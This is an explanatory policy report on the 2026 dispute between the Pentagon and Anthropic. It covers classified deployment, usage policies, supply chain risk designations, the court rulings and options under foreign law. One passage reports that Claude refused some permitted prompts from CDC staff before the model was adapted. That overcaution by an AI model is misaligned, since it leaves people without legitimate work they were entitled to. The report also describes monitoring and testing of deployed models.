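# How governments can engage AI firms and independent evaluators in adopting frontier AI for defence

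## How armed forces obtain frontier AI, and the dispute of 2026

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies build them, mainly for civilian customers, and supply them to armed forces and intelligence agencies. In the United States the main suppliers are Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. CBS News, in *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, cited a person familiar with the military's use of Claude, Anthropic's model, who said that its main task is to sift through large amounts of intelligence reports and summarise them faster than a human analyst could. AI analysis also supports targeting. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS News in March 2026, during the war with Iran, that the military was working through roughly a thousand potential targets a day, with AI doing analysis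 that used to take days and a human still in the loop.

In early 2026 the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the present administration calls the Department of War) disagreed with Anthropic over who sets the limits on such uses. The Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude for anything the law allows. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The government then ordered its agencies to stop using the company's products and declared the company a supply chain risk. Much of the dispute was about who can see or change a model once the military has it.

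### Who takes part

The developer trains the model, decides how it should behave and sets the terms on which customers may use it. Its staff know how they made the model and where it failed in testing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cited this kind of knowledge in an email to the Pentagon on 15 January 2026. He wrote that the limits Anthropic proposed came from knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and were not an attempt to second-guess the military on its operations. The email appears in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in one of Anthropic's two lawsuits against the government. The developer's knowledge is incomplete, however. Axios, in *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*, cited a source close to the talks who said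 that the companies do not fully understand how their models will respond in certain situations, or why.

A cloud host and an integrator stand between the developer and the military. The host runs the computers, and the integrator builds the software through which officers and analysts use the model. On the route that first brought Claude to defence agencies, the host is Amazon Web Services (AWS) and the integrator is Palantir, a data-analysis company. These firms know which products contain the model, which databases feed it and which other programs act on its answers, but the customer may not. Breaking Defense noted in *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) that software companies subcontract and partner with one another so much that users cannot always tell when an application relies on Anthropic.

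The military user knows the mission, the classified data and the questions its staff type in, and Anthropic sees none of these. But the user cannot see how the model came to behave as it does. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic, complained of having to operate a "black box".

An evaluator tests the model or checks the developer's claims about it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers do some of this themselves. A third-party evaluator is an organisation that is neither the developer nor the user. The US and UK governments run their own testing bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the AI Security Institute (AISI). An outside evaluator that has run the same tests on several companies' models knows how they compare, which no single developer does, and has no sale that depends on the result. But it may see only the model's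 answers, and may know little about the setting in which the armed forces will rely on them.

A standards body brings together members from companies, governments and laboratories to agree on how to test models and how much evidence to require, so that each buyer does not have to work this out alone. Of the organisations involved, it has the least direct role in military use, since it neither handles the models nor takes part in missions.

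### From a commercial service to a classified network

Ordinary customers use Claude over the internet. Classified networks have no open connection to the internet, so a copy of the model has to run inside them, on machines the government has accredited for secret data.

In November 2024, Palantir, AWS and Anthropic announced that defence and intelligence customers could use Claude within Palantir's AI platform, through Amazon SageMaker, in an environment accredited to the Pentagon's Impact Level 6. Systems at that level can hold information up to "secret", one step below top secret, according to OODA Loop. In March 2025 Anthropic added Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users only. These can analyse documents marked "Top Secret", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). A Pentagon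 security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. Palantir is also the main channel through which Anthropic's models reach the UK Ministry of Defence, according to Rosen's *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*.

Every new Claude model must be tested before the military may use it in operations. The cloud providers and the Pentagon run security tests and their own evaluations, in which they give the model prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its behaviour with baseline results and human responses. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises this work, though it responds to the Pentagon's feedback and requests. After approval, the installed copy does not learn from use or degrade on its own, and Anthropic cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or read the prompts. The Northern District of California based these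 findings on evidence from Anthropic that the government did not rebut. At a hearing in March, the government's lawyer said he was not aware of the Pentagon having any knowledge that Anthropic could change its products without the department's consent, and that an audit of the question was under way.

The developer remains involved after delivery, because models become outdated quickly and Claude can't be patched like ordinary software. Anthropic has to train a new model, which replaces the old one entirely. The Department of War (2026) demanded in its January 2026 strategy memorandum that the latest models reach its users within 30 days of their public release, and made this "a primary procurement criterion". A military that buys on those terms returns to the developer several times a year, and each time gets a model whose behaviour the developer has shaped afresh.

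This is why two federal courts could stress opposite things about the same product. The California court stressed that Anthropic has no access to a deployed model. The federal appeals court in Washington, in a passage that Bot Mutiny quoted in *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), answered that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber" and that Anthropic's training shapes every new version. Both descriptions are correct, because the first concerns the model in service and the second concerns its successors. Whether Anthropic's influence over new versions is a danger depends heavily on whether testing before deployment would catch an unwelcome change, and the government did not explain in its record why its own tests would be insufficient.

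A buyer may also need the developer's help when a model does not suit its work. In 2025 the standard commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to adapt the model to the agency's mission. Government lawyers later cited the episode against the company, but the California court found no sign that the agency thought the refusals malicious or negligent, or that it was unhappy with the fix. A buyer on bad terms with its supplier would have to manage without such help or find a new supplier. A senior official conceded to Axios that replacing Claude would be massively disruptive.

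### Usage policies and technical safeguards

Anthropic protects the commercial version of Claude in three ways. It trains the model to follow human values and intentions more reliably, which the industry calls alignment. It runs monitoring software that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. It also has a usage policy, which sets written limits on what customers may do with the model.

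Training and monitoring are technical safeguards that act on the model or its traffic, whatever the customer has signed. A usage policy is a promise by the customer. If the customer breaks it, the model may well keep answering, and the supplier's recourse is to complain, go to court or end the contract, provided it learns of the breach. A technical safeguard can stop work that nobody objects to, as happened at the health agency. On a classified network, the model could do work that the contract forbids.

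Anthropic relies mainly on contractual promises to limit how the military versions of Claude are used. Claude Gov keeps only a limited monitor, which records a risk score for each prompt but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The California court called the usage policy for Pentagon work "a purely contractual limit", and Anthropic has no technical means to enforce it. In February, people close to the talks disagreed about how much Anthropic could see. One source told Axios that the company could not see enough of the Pentagon's operations to be comfortable with every use of its model; another said that it could, and was confident that users kept to the policy. Evidence that later came before the court favours the first source's account, since the company has no direct view of how the Pentagon uses Claude.

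The policy for government users was also looser than the one for the public. By January 2026 it allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection. It had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

### The dispute, July 2025 to March 2026

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office announced agreements with Anthropic, Google and xAI worth up to $200 million each. OpenAI had received a similar award the month before, Breaking Defense (2025) reported. MeriTalk quoted the office as saying the purpose was "to develop agentic AI workflows across a variety of mission areas", meaning software that carries out tasks with little supervision. Anthropic's two restrictions were already in force, and the Pentagon did not object to them. For the next several months, Claude was the only one of the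 four companies' models on classified systems. The other three ran on unclassified systems, and their makers had lifted their ordinary safeguards for that use.

The disagreement began in the autumn, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for giving its three million staff access to AI. Officials told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two. According to Michael, the company's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to either. He later described this as a demand for an approval role in operational decisions. Anthropic replied that it had never sought to dictate how the government runs its missions and had offered contract language disclaiming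 any such authority.

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, made the Pentagon's position general policy in a strategy memorandum. The memorandum called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" and gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. These any-lawful-use clauses override the supplier's own policy.

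The dispute worsened over the use of Claude in the American military operation that captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, on 3 January. The Pentagon maintained that an Anthropic executive afterwards raised concerns about this use with a contractor. Anthropic denied it, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use. Michael nevertheless concluded that a supplier with doubts might one day disable its software. He told the press that a company cannot sell AI to the department and then not "let it do Department of War things".

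Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. The only detailed account comes from Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, and the government has not disputed it. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had other vendors who "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". Otherwise, he said, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers government systems, and shut it out of work with the Pentagon and its partners. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on orders needed for national defence, to make the company supply Claude without the restrictions.

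Anthropic refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) accepted that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but explained the company's two exceptions. On surveillance, he objected that the law lets the government buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, which AI can assemble into a full picture of anyone's life, "automatically and at massive scale". On weapons, he wrote that fully autonomous systems, which select and engage targets with no human involved, might one day prove critical to national defence, but that present AI systems "are simply not reliable enough" to run them. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability, but the Pentagon had not accepted. The company asked to go on serving the military "with our two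 requested safeguards in place", and promised to help with a smooth handover if the Pentagon preferred another supplier.

The Pentagon had said publicly that it did not intend to conduct mass surveillance or remove humans from targeting decisions, and it argued that the uses Anthropic feared were already illegal. On that view, the restrictions only gave a private company a say over military affairs. Anthropic still wanted them in the contract, and its spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the Pentagon's latest wording came with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will". The magazine added that the two sides might simply be defining "autonomous" and "surveillance" differently.

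At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, a little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology. Agencies that relied on it, such as the Pentagon, would have six months to phase it out. Trump wrote that the decision on how the military fights belongs to the commander-in-chief, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during the transition. About an hour later, Hegseth wrote that the Pentagon "must have full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose" and that Anthropic's true aim was "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Hegseth also declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded in court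 that this declaration had no legal effect. Within days, the Treasury, the State Department and other civilian agencies had begun cutting Claude off.

On 3 March, Hegseth signed a determination that Anthropic was a supply chain risk. It was based on two procurement laws and a four-page memorandum by Michael, who cited the usage terms, the supposed approval role, the questions about the overseas operation and the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." The Pentagon made the designation public on 5 March (Toropin, 2026).

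On 6 March Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, ordered commanders to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days, including those for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. (The California court dates the order 5 March, but the copy CBS News obtained is dated 6 March.) Contractors had to stop using Claude on defence work within the same period. Only Davies could grant exemptions, for mission-critical work with no viable alternative. A second memorandum, dated 2 April, restarted the 180-day period, moving the deadline from 2 September to 29 September. Breaking Defense found that it was almost identical to the first but omitted the phrase "an unacceptable supply chain risk".

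By then OpenAI had signed its own agreement with the Pentagon, and Anthropic had filed its two lawsuits. In mid-March the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to begin moving off the Anthropic tools then supporting operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). A court in California ruled for Anthropic in August, and a court in Washington ruled for the government in September. Anthropic has asked the Washington court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as open in November.

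Neither side disputes that the Pentagon may drop a supplier whose terms it dislikes. They disagree about compulsion, which means ordering a company to supply the government, or penalising it beyond the loss of the contract for refusing the government's terms. The military will need companies' cooperation to get the next model and to fix it when it goes wrong. One question is whether compulsion makes the company subjected to it, or others watching, less willing to cooperate. Another is what good engagement would require of the armed forces, the developers, and the people who test models and set standards for them, since each knows things the others need to know.

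## How a government can force a supplier's hand

A government that can't get the terms it wants from an AI company can spend its money elsewhere, penalise the refusal so that the company loses more than the sale, or order the company to supply it. Only the last two are compulsion. The three are easy to confuse in the Anthropic dispute because the government did or threatened all of them within four days.

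Nobody disputes that the government and a supplier may each decline to do business with the other. When Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California first blocked the government's measures, on 26 March 2026, she noted that her order did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or stop it from moving to other suppliers. The America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief for the government in the Washington case, accepts that a company may "criticize the government and decline its business", but holds that it may not keep a veto once the military depends on its product.

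One way to tell a penalty from a lost sale is to compare the company that refused with one that never bid. If the government has only declined to buy, both end up in the same position. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years. The company estimated that the government's combined measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and several billion dollars in 2026 alone. This is Anthropic's own forecast, and Lin's injunction came before anyone could check it, but the government submitted no evidence against it. The damage had also begun to spread beyond defence, as one partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

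### Sorting the acts of 2026

The Pentagon's decision to stop using Claude was a refusal to buy, but Hegseth's declaration that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic was a penalty. His lawyers later admitted that the declaration had no legal basis and argued that it therefore had no effect. Lin disagreed because the Pentagon could have enforced it quietly by passing over contractors who ignored it, and because law firms were already warning clients to reconsider their ties with Anthropic.

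President Trump's order to every agency is harder to classify. Lin distinguished the government's power as a customer, which covers ending or refusing a contract, from its power as a sovereign, which it uses when it makes a public example of one company to deter others. Agencies routinely choose their own software, and eight of them told the court that they had only been doing "internal IT housekeeping". Lin considered the order's effect on Anthropic, which could compete for federal work like any other company before 27 February and was permanently barred from doing so across the whole government afterwards. Courts give the government more latitude over speech when it acts as a customer, but the government's lawyer conceded at the hearing that this latitude does not extend to actions beyond keeping or ending contracts.

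The announcements of 27 February also ordered Anthropic to keep supplying its services. Hegseth wrote that the company "will continue to provide" them for up to six months, and Trump threatened legal consequences if it did not help. Neither named a law that would oblige it to do so. Amodei had already offered to assist with a handover, so no one had to test whether the orders were binding. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, Anthropic pointed out to the appeals court that the Pentagon was contradicting itself by requiring Claude for its own use while forbidding its contractors to use it.

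A later measure also restricts a supplier's freedom to withdraw. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that a presidential memorandum in June barred vendors from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that the armed forces depend on unless the government approved first. Such a memorandum instructs officials, so it would normally bind a company only through a contract or a statute. If the rule is written into a contract that the company is free to refuse, it is a condition of sale.

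The government defends the supply chain risk designation as a security measure. This defence has some merit, because a buyer that does not want a certain component may reasonably tell its contractors to leave it out, and in that respect a designation is a refusal to buy the component indirectly. But on 24 February Hegseth presented the designation as the consequence of Anthropic not signing. A measure that a company can avoid by signing a contract is a penalty for not signing. Government lawyers later argued that the real worry was hidden changes to future models, "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic would have been designated even if it had signed. If so, Hegseth had not offered Anthropic a real choice.

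### Priority orders under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act (DPA) is the only American instrument designed to make companies supply. It lets the president require a company to accept an order needed for national defence and fill it ahead of other customers' orders. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, the government marks a purchase order with a priority rating, and the supplier must normally accept it and reschedule other work around it. Wilful refusal is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison and a fine of up to $10,000. The Act also protects the supplier from claims by customers whose orders are delayed as a result.

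These powers were designed for shortages, but the Pentagon already had Claude and Hegseth wanted it on different terms. It is doubtful whether a priority order can change the terms. The regulations forbid a supplier to offer priority orders worse terms than comparable ordinary ones, but they let it reject an order if the buyer will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". Anthropic could argue that its usage policy is such a term, since its other customers also accept one and the Pentagon's version was already looser than the public's. The government could reply that a limit on use is not a term of sale. It could also use a separate power in the Act, which lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities on conditions that he sets. Neither of the courts that heard Anthropic's cases had to decide this question.

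The government has a stronger case for using the Defense Production Act (DPA) to remove contract terms than to change the model itself. Removing the terms requires no new work from Anthropic. The copy of Claude on the classified network would run as before, and the company would lose only its right to object. But a version of Claude retrained to do what the present one refuses would be a new product, and the regulations let a supplier reject orders for things it does not supply. Anthropic would probably also argue that forced retraining is compelled speech, since training determines what the model writes. So the DPA might plausibly remove the usage policy, but it is a weak tool for changing how the model behaves, and the military would still have a model that refuses whatever its developer trained it to refuse.

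The government had previously used the Defense Production Act (DPA) on AI companies only to obtain information. In 2023 President Biden used it to require developers of the largest models to report on their training and safety tests, and Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Hegseth's threat went well beyond this, and it later hurt the government in court. Lin observed that invoking the DPA would have meant that Anthropic was essential to national security, yet three days after raising that possibility, the government announced that the company was a threat to national security.

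### Any-lawful-use clauses

The "any lawful use" wording that Hegseth ordered for Pentagon contracts in January is only a condition of purchase, so a company that dislikes it can decline to sell. However, a customer of the Pentagon's size can press hard for it. Civilian agencies may adopt similar terms. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys on their behalf, proposed a clause licensing AI systems for any lawful government purpose.

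Such a clause binds only the companies that sign it. It removes the supplier's contractual objections but leaves the model unchanged, and the supplier doesn't have to retrain it unless the contract separately requires that. It also leaves existing law as the only restraint on use, which Anthropic objected to in the case of surveillance.

The situation changes if a supplier that refuses the clause risks a designation as well as a lost contract. Two supply chain laws determine whether it does.

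### Two supply chain laws

Congress passed the older law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in 2010 because it was concerned that a globalised technology industry had left the Pentagon open to attack through the products it buys. The law lets the secretary of defense keep a supplier out of national security systems, such as those for intelligence, command and control, and weapons. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by foreign intelligence services, terrorists or "other hostile elements".

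The secretary must first consult procurement officials and find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. He must also explain to congressional committees which alternatives he considered. The Pentagon's regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence.

The law is narrower than Hegseth's public statement suggested, and gives him no power over other agencies' purchases. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, advised that the contract clauses that put § 3252 into effect apply only to the performance of covered defence contracts, and leave contractors free to deal with Anthropic in other work. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, Justice Department lawyers conceded in the California case that the designation would not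 even stop a contractor from using Claude, under a general licence, to write software for a national security system. That concession is hard to reconcile with a fear that Anthropic might sabotage the model.

The newer law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), gives heads of agencies, including civilian ones, a similar power over the information technology they buy (41 U.S.C. § 4713). It defines risk more broadly but gives the supplier more procedural protection.

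| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | FASCSA, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| With what effect on the system or product | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" its function | "deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" its function |
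| Notice to the supplier beforehand | Not in the statute, though the Constitution may require it | Required, unless the agency finds an urgent national security interest |
| Where the supplier can sue | A federal district court | The D.C. Circuit only |

Hegseth used both laws against Anthropic on 3 March, so Anthropic filed two court cases on 9 March. Section 3252 has no special route to court, so Anthropic challenged that designation in its home district in California. Under FASCSA, a supplier must file its challenge within 60 days in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

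### Two courts, two answers

On 27 August Lin granted Anthropic summary judgment, a ruling made without a trial because the important facts are not in dispute. Anthropic won its claims on free speech, due process and the laws that govern how agencies act. It lost its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, which Lin thought it had barely argued. She also ruled for several agencies that had taken no action against the company or only interim steps.

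The D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the government on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed the kind of risk FASCSA covers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

The two outcomes are compatible as far as the statutes go. Lin held that § 3252 is aimed at "covert acts or hacks", and that a supplier which argues openly over contract terms is not an adversary planning sabotage. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with her reading of that narrower law. It applied a different definition, and much of its decision rests on two verbs in it.

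Anthropic argued that "manipulate" and "deny" imply bad intent, because Congress wrote the law to target hostile states and other bad actors. The majority readily assumed that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It relied on dictionary meanings. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) reports that these were "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" for "manipulate" and "to decline to grant or allow" for "deny". CCIA is a technology trade association that filed a brief for Anthropic, but its account of the definitions fits the other reports of the opinion. By these definitions, a developer that shapes its model to disallow some uses has manipulated the product so as to deny a function.

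Because "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", Henderson thought it should mean something similar, namely subversive acts carried out by deception. She concluded that Congress had not meant it to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government dislikes.

The text partly supports each side. "Any person" helps the majority, since Congress had written "adversary" in 2010 and chose a wider term in 2018. The word "maliciously" can also help the majority, because it suggests that Congress mentioned motive where it wanted motive to count. But if skilful control of a product is enough to count as manipulation, the more sinister verbs in the list are almost redundant, because anyone who sabotages a product has already manipulated it. I think Henderson would have the better argument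 if the text did not say "any person", but the wording leaves real room for doubt.

Every developer of frontier AI trains its models to refuse some requests, so on the majority's reading every one of them could meet the definition. The definition therefore limits very little, and a supplier has to rely on the other safeguards, chiefly the rule that the agency must consider less intrusive measures. Lin found only boilerplate about such measures in the § 3252 record, and held that a bare statement was not a reasoned finding. The D.C. Circuit, however, accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" and avoid the delay and expense of examining each contractor's use of Claude.

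### Where the courts disagree about the facts

The difference between the statutes does not explain everything. The courts also disagreed about why the government acted.

Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Michael had counted the company's statements to the press against it in his memorandum, and Hegseth had attacked its "rhetoric" and "ideology" in a post. The sanctions came the day after Amodei's public statement. Michael wrote the risk assessment in place of the intelligence under secretary, while he was also the Pentagon's negotiator. He dated it one working day after Hegseth had announced the result. His explanation then changed. On 17 March he told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but a week later he wrote only about the risks of new versions. By the summer the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier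 than any other "black box" model, so its only remaining reason specific to Anthropic was that it didn't trust the company.

At the hearing in May, Katsas and Rao suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the government's lack of trust in the vendor could justify the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). They accepted in their opinion that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety is protected speech, but held that the company was excluded because it had refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because of its advocacy.

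There is good evidence for both accounts, and both motives may well have played a part. Hegseth's threat of 24 February supports the D.C. Circuit's account, since he tied it to the contract term and made it two days before Amodei's statement. His post of 27 February supports Lin's account, as does her observation that nobody at the Pentagon had mentioned a supply chain risk until newspapers reported the dispute.

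Which court is right about motive matters little to the question of compulsion. If the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for not accepting a term, it penalised a refusal, which the D.C. Circuit has held that FASCSA permits. In its April order declining to suspend the designation, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the court had already named Anthropic's refusal as the impetus for the designation. Henderson wrote that whoever replaces Anthropic must agree to the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". A supplier that refuses an any-lawful-use clause therefore risks more than losing the sale.

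The courts also disagreed about notice. Anthropic learned the grounds for its designation on 19 March, more than two weeks after it was designated. Lin held that the Constitution required the Pentagon to disclose the grounds beforehand and let the company respond, because nothing in the record showed urgency. She thought a response might have mattered, because the memorandum relied on a mistake about Anthropic's access to deployed models that the company could easily have corrected. The D.C. Circuit held that the need to move quickly justified giving notice afterwards. It added that any breach of FASCSA's own notice rule was harmless, because Anthropic later put its case and Hegseth rejected it on 3 June.

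This part of the Washington ruling looks the most open to challenge. On 18 August the same court had decided a case brought by Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors that the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". According to Lin, that decision means the government must normally warn a company and show it the unclassified evidence before attaching such a label, unless it can show a particular need to act quickly.

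At the Pentagon, Anthropic's loss in Washington mattered more than its win in California. Lin's ruling removed the § 3252 designation and the bar on civilian agencies, but either statute can keep Claude out of defence systems on its own. A week after her decision, Michael announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* (2026).

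### The petition for rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) sets out its arguments. Anthropic contends that the majority's reading gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and requires no evidence of hostility. It objects that he avoided FASCSA's notice rule by asserting urgency in a single sentence. It says the court gave an American company less due process protection than its precedents give alleged foreign terrorist organisations. It also argues that the majority overlooked the Pentagon's own words in finding no retaliation.

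The court had not ruled on the petition by 20 November. Full-court rehearings are rare, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks one is likely here because in three major cases since 2018 the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are limited evidence for that forecast. The California ruling may not be final either. When Lin issued it, the government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

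### What British and European law would allow

The UK could exclude a supplier fairly easily. Under the Procurement Act 2023 a public buyer may reject a company that poses a threat to national security, and a minister may put it on a public debarment list. The minister must notify the company first, and the company can appeal to the courts. Since the Act does not define a threat to national security, a British court could face an argument much like the one over "manipulate".

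Forcing a company to supply would be harder. The nearest general power is in the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets ministers make emergency regulations when war or terrorism threatens serious damage to the country's security. A disagreement over contract terms would not come close to meeting that test. The regulations can requisition property, but they lapse after 30 days, or sooner if Parliament does not approve them.

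The EU's AI Act does not cover AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Constantin concludes that a European developer refusing a military use could rely only on its contract and would have no designation to challenge. That is right about the AI Act, but EU procurement law has a counterpart to the American designation. The 2009 directive on defence procurement lets a buyer exclude a company that it finds too unreliable to trust with the state's security, and the buyer may rely on secret evidence. Member states hold most of the powers to order supply. France, the home of the AI developer Mistral, can requisition services for national defence, and a 2023 law lets it make defence contractors give priority to the state's orders. Such powers would be much less effective against Anthropic or OpenAI, which have their headquarters and most of their engineers in the United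 States.

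## The case for supply on the government's terms

Hegseth, Michael and their supporters argue that the state should decide how the armed forces use AI, and that suppliers should have no say beyond what the law requires. They reason that elected leaders, not companies, answer for the use of force, which the law and the Pentagon's own rules already limit. They also argue that a supplier that can refuse or withdraw in a crisis puts soldiers at risk, and that China's armed forces face no such refusals. If one American company rejects the terms, they say, others will accept them.

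Some critics of the government's conduct accept much of this. An interviewee in The New York Times' *Why the Pentagon Wants to Destroy Anthropic* thought "the punishment is the real question" but agreed with the administration that political leaders, not Amodei, should decide when autonomous weapons are ready.

### Who answers for the use of force

In February 2026, Michael argued that the government should set the rules for military use of AI because it is democratically accountable. He said that Congress writes bills, the president signs them and agencies write the regulations, and that he would not let a company add policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed" (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use*, 2026). Leamer (2026), who runs a nonprofit that promotes American AI, wrote in The Washington Times that officials "answer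 to voters. Private contractors do not."

Palmer Luckey, the founder of the arms maker Anduril, thinks a defence company that sets limits beyond the law is asking for a "corporatocracy". Angelo (2026), in *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong*, reported that Luckey pointed to Google, which left Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage, after its employees protested in 2018. He said he would follow the government's decisions about whom he can sell to.

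But a company that withholds its product from one use has not made policy for the country, because the government can use another product for that purpose. Luckey's example also mixes two kinds of rule. Governments routinely forbid arms makers to sell to certain buyers, such as enemies, but this does not oblige the makers to sell to their own government for every purpose. The best reply is that Claude was the only frontier model on the classified networks, so Anthropic's terms in practice limited what the military could do. That was true in early 2026, but it becomes less true as the Pentagon brings in rival models.

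Elected officials also disagreed with one another. Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate subcommittee that funds defence, called Anthropic's two limits "commonsense policies" in his office's *Ranking Member Coons statement on Pentagon–Anthropic dispute* (2026). One senator can't direct the armed forces, and the D.C. Circuit held that balancing the risks is a job for the president and the secretary. Still, much of this work is secret, and voters can hold the executive to account only for what they or their representatives find out.

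### Whether the law is limit enough

The Pentagon maintained that existing rules covered the uses Anthropic feared. Shortly before the February deadline, Michael offered contract language acknowledging the existing surveillance laws and autonomous weapons policies, but he would not write the prohibitions themselves into the contract. He also invited Anthropic to take part in the Pentagon's AI ethics board. "At some level, you have to trust your military to do the right thing," he said in CBS News' *Pentagon official on Anthropic AI feud*. He added that if the military used AI unlawfully, "that's on us".

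Relying on surveillance law is a problem because legislators wrote much of it when surveillance took a lot of labour. Elly Rostoum, writing for the think tank CEPA, imagines a linguist at the National Security Agency who can interpret all 22 Arabic dialects. Someone that rare would be saved for the most important targets. An AI system that handles every dialect at once removes that restraint, because watching one more person takes almost no extra labour. The same statute then permits far more surveillance in practice, though nobody voted for the change. Amodei's worry about purchased records is an example.

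Michael's answer is that Congress can change the law. "If Congress wants to act, great," he told The Daily Wire. This is a good answer to who should close the gap in the law. A supplier's usage policy is a poor substitute for legislation, since it covers one product and is written by people nobody elected. But until Congress acts, an any-lawful-use clause lets the government do everything the gap allows.

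The limits on autonomous weapons are weaker in a different way because, apart from the laws of war, they are largely Pentagon policy, which a secretary can rewrite. In his January memorandum, Hegseth told officials to bring all existing AI guidance into line with it. In the same document, the Department of War declared that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and listed testing and certification rules among the possible "blockers" to remove.

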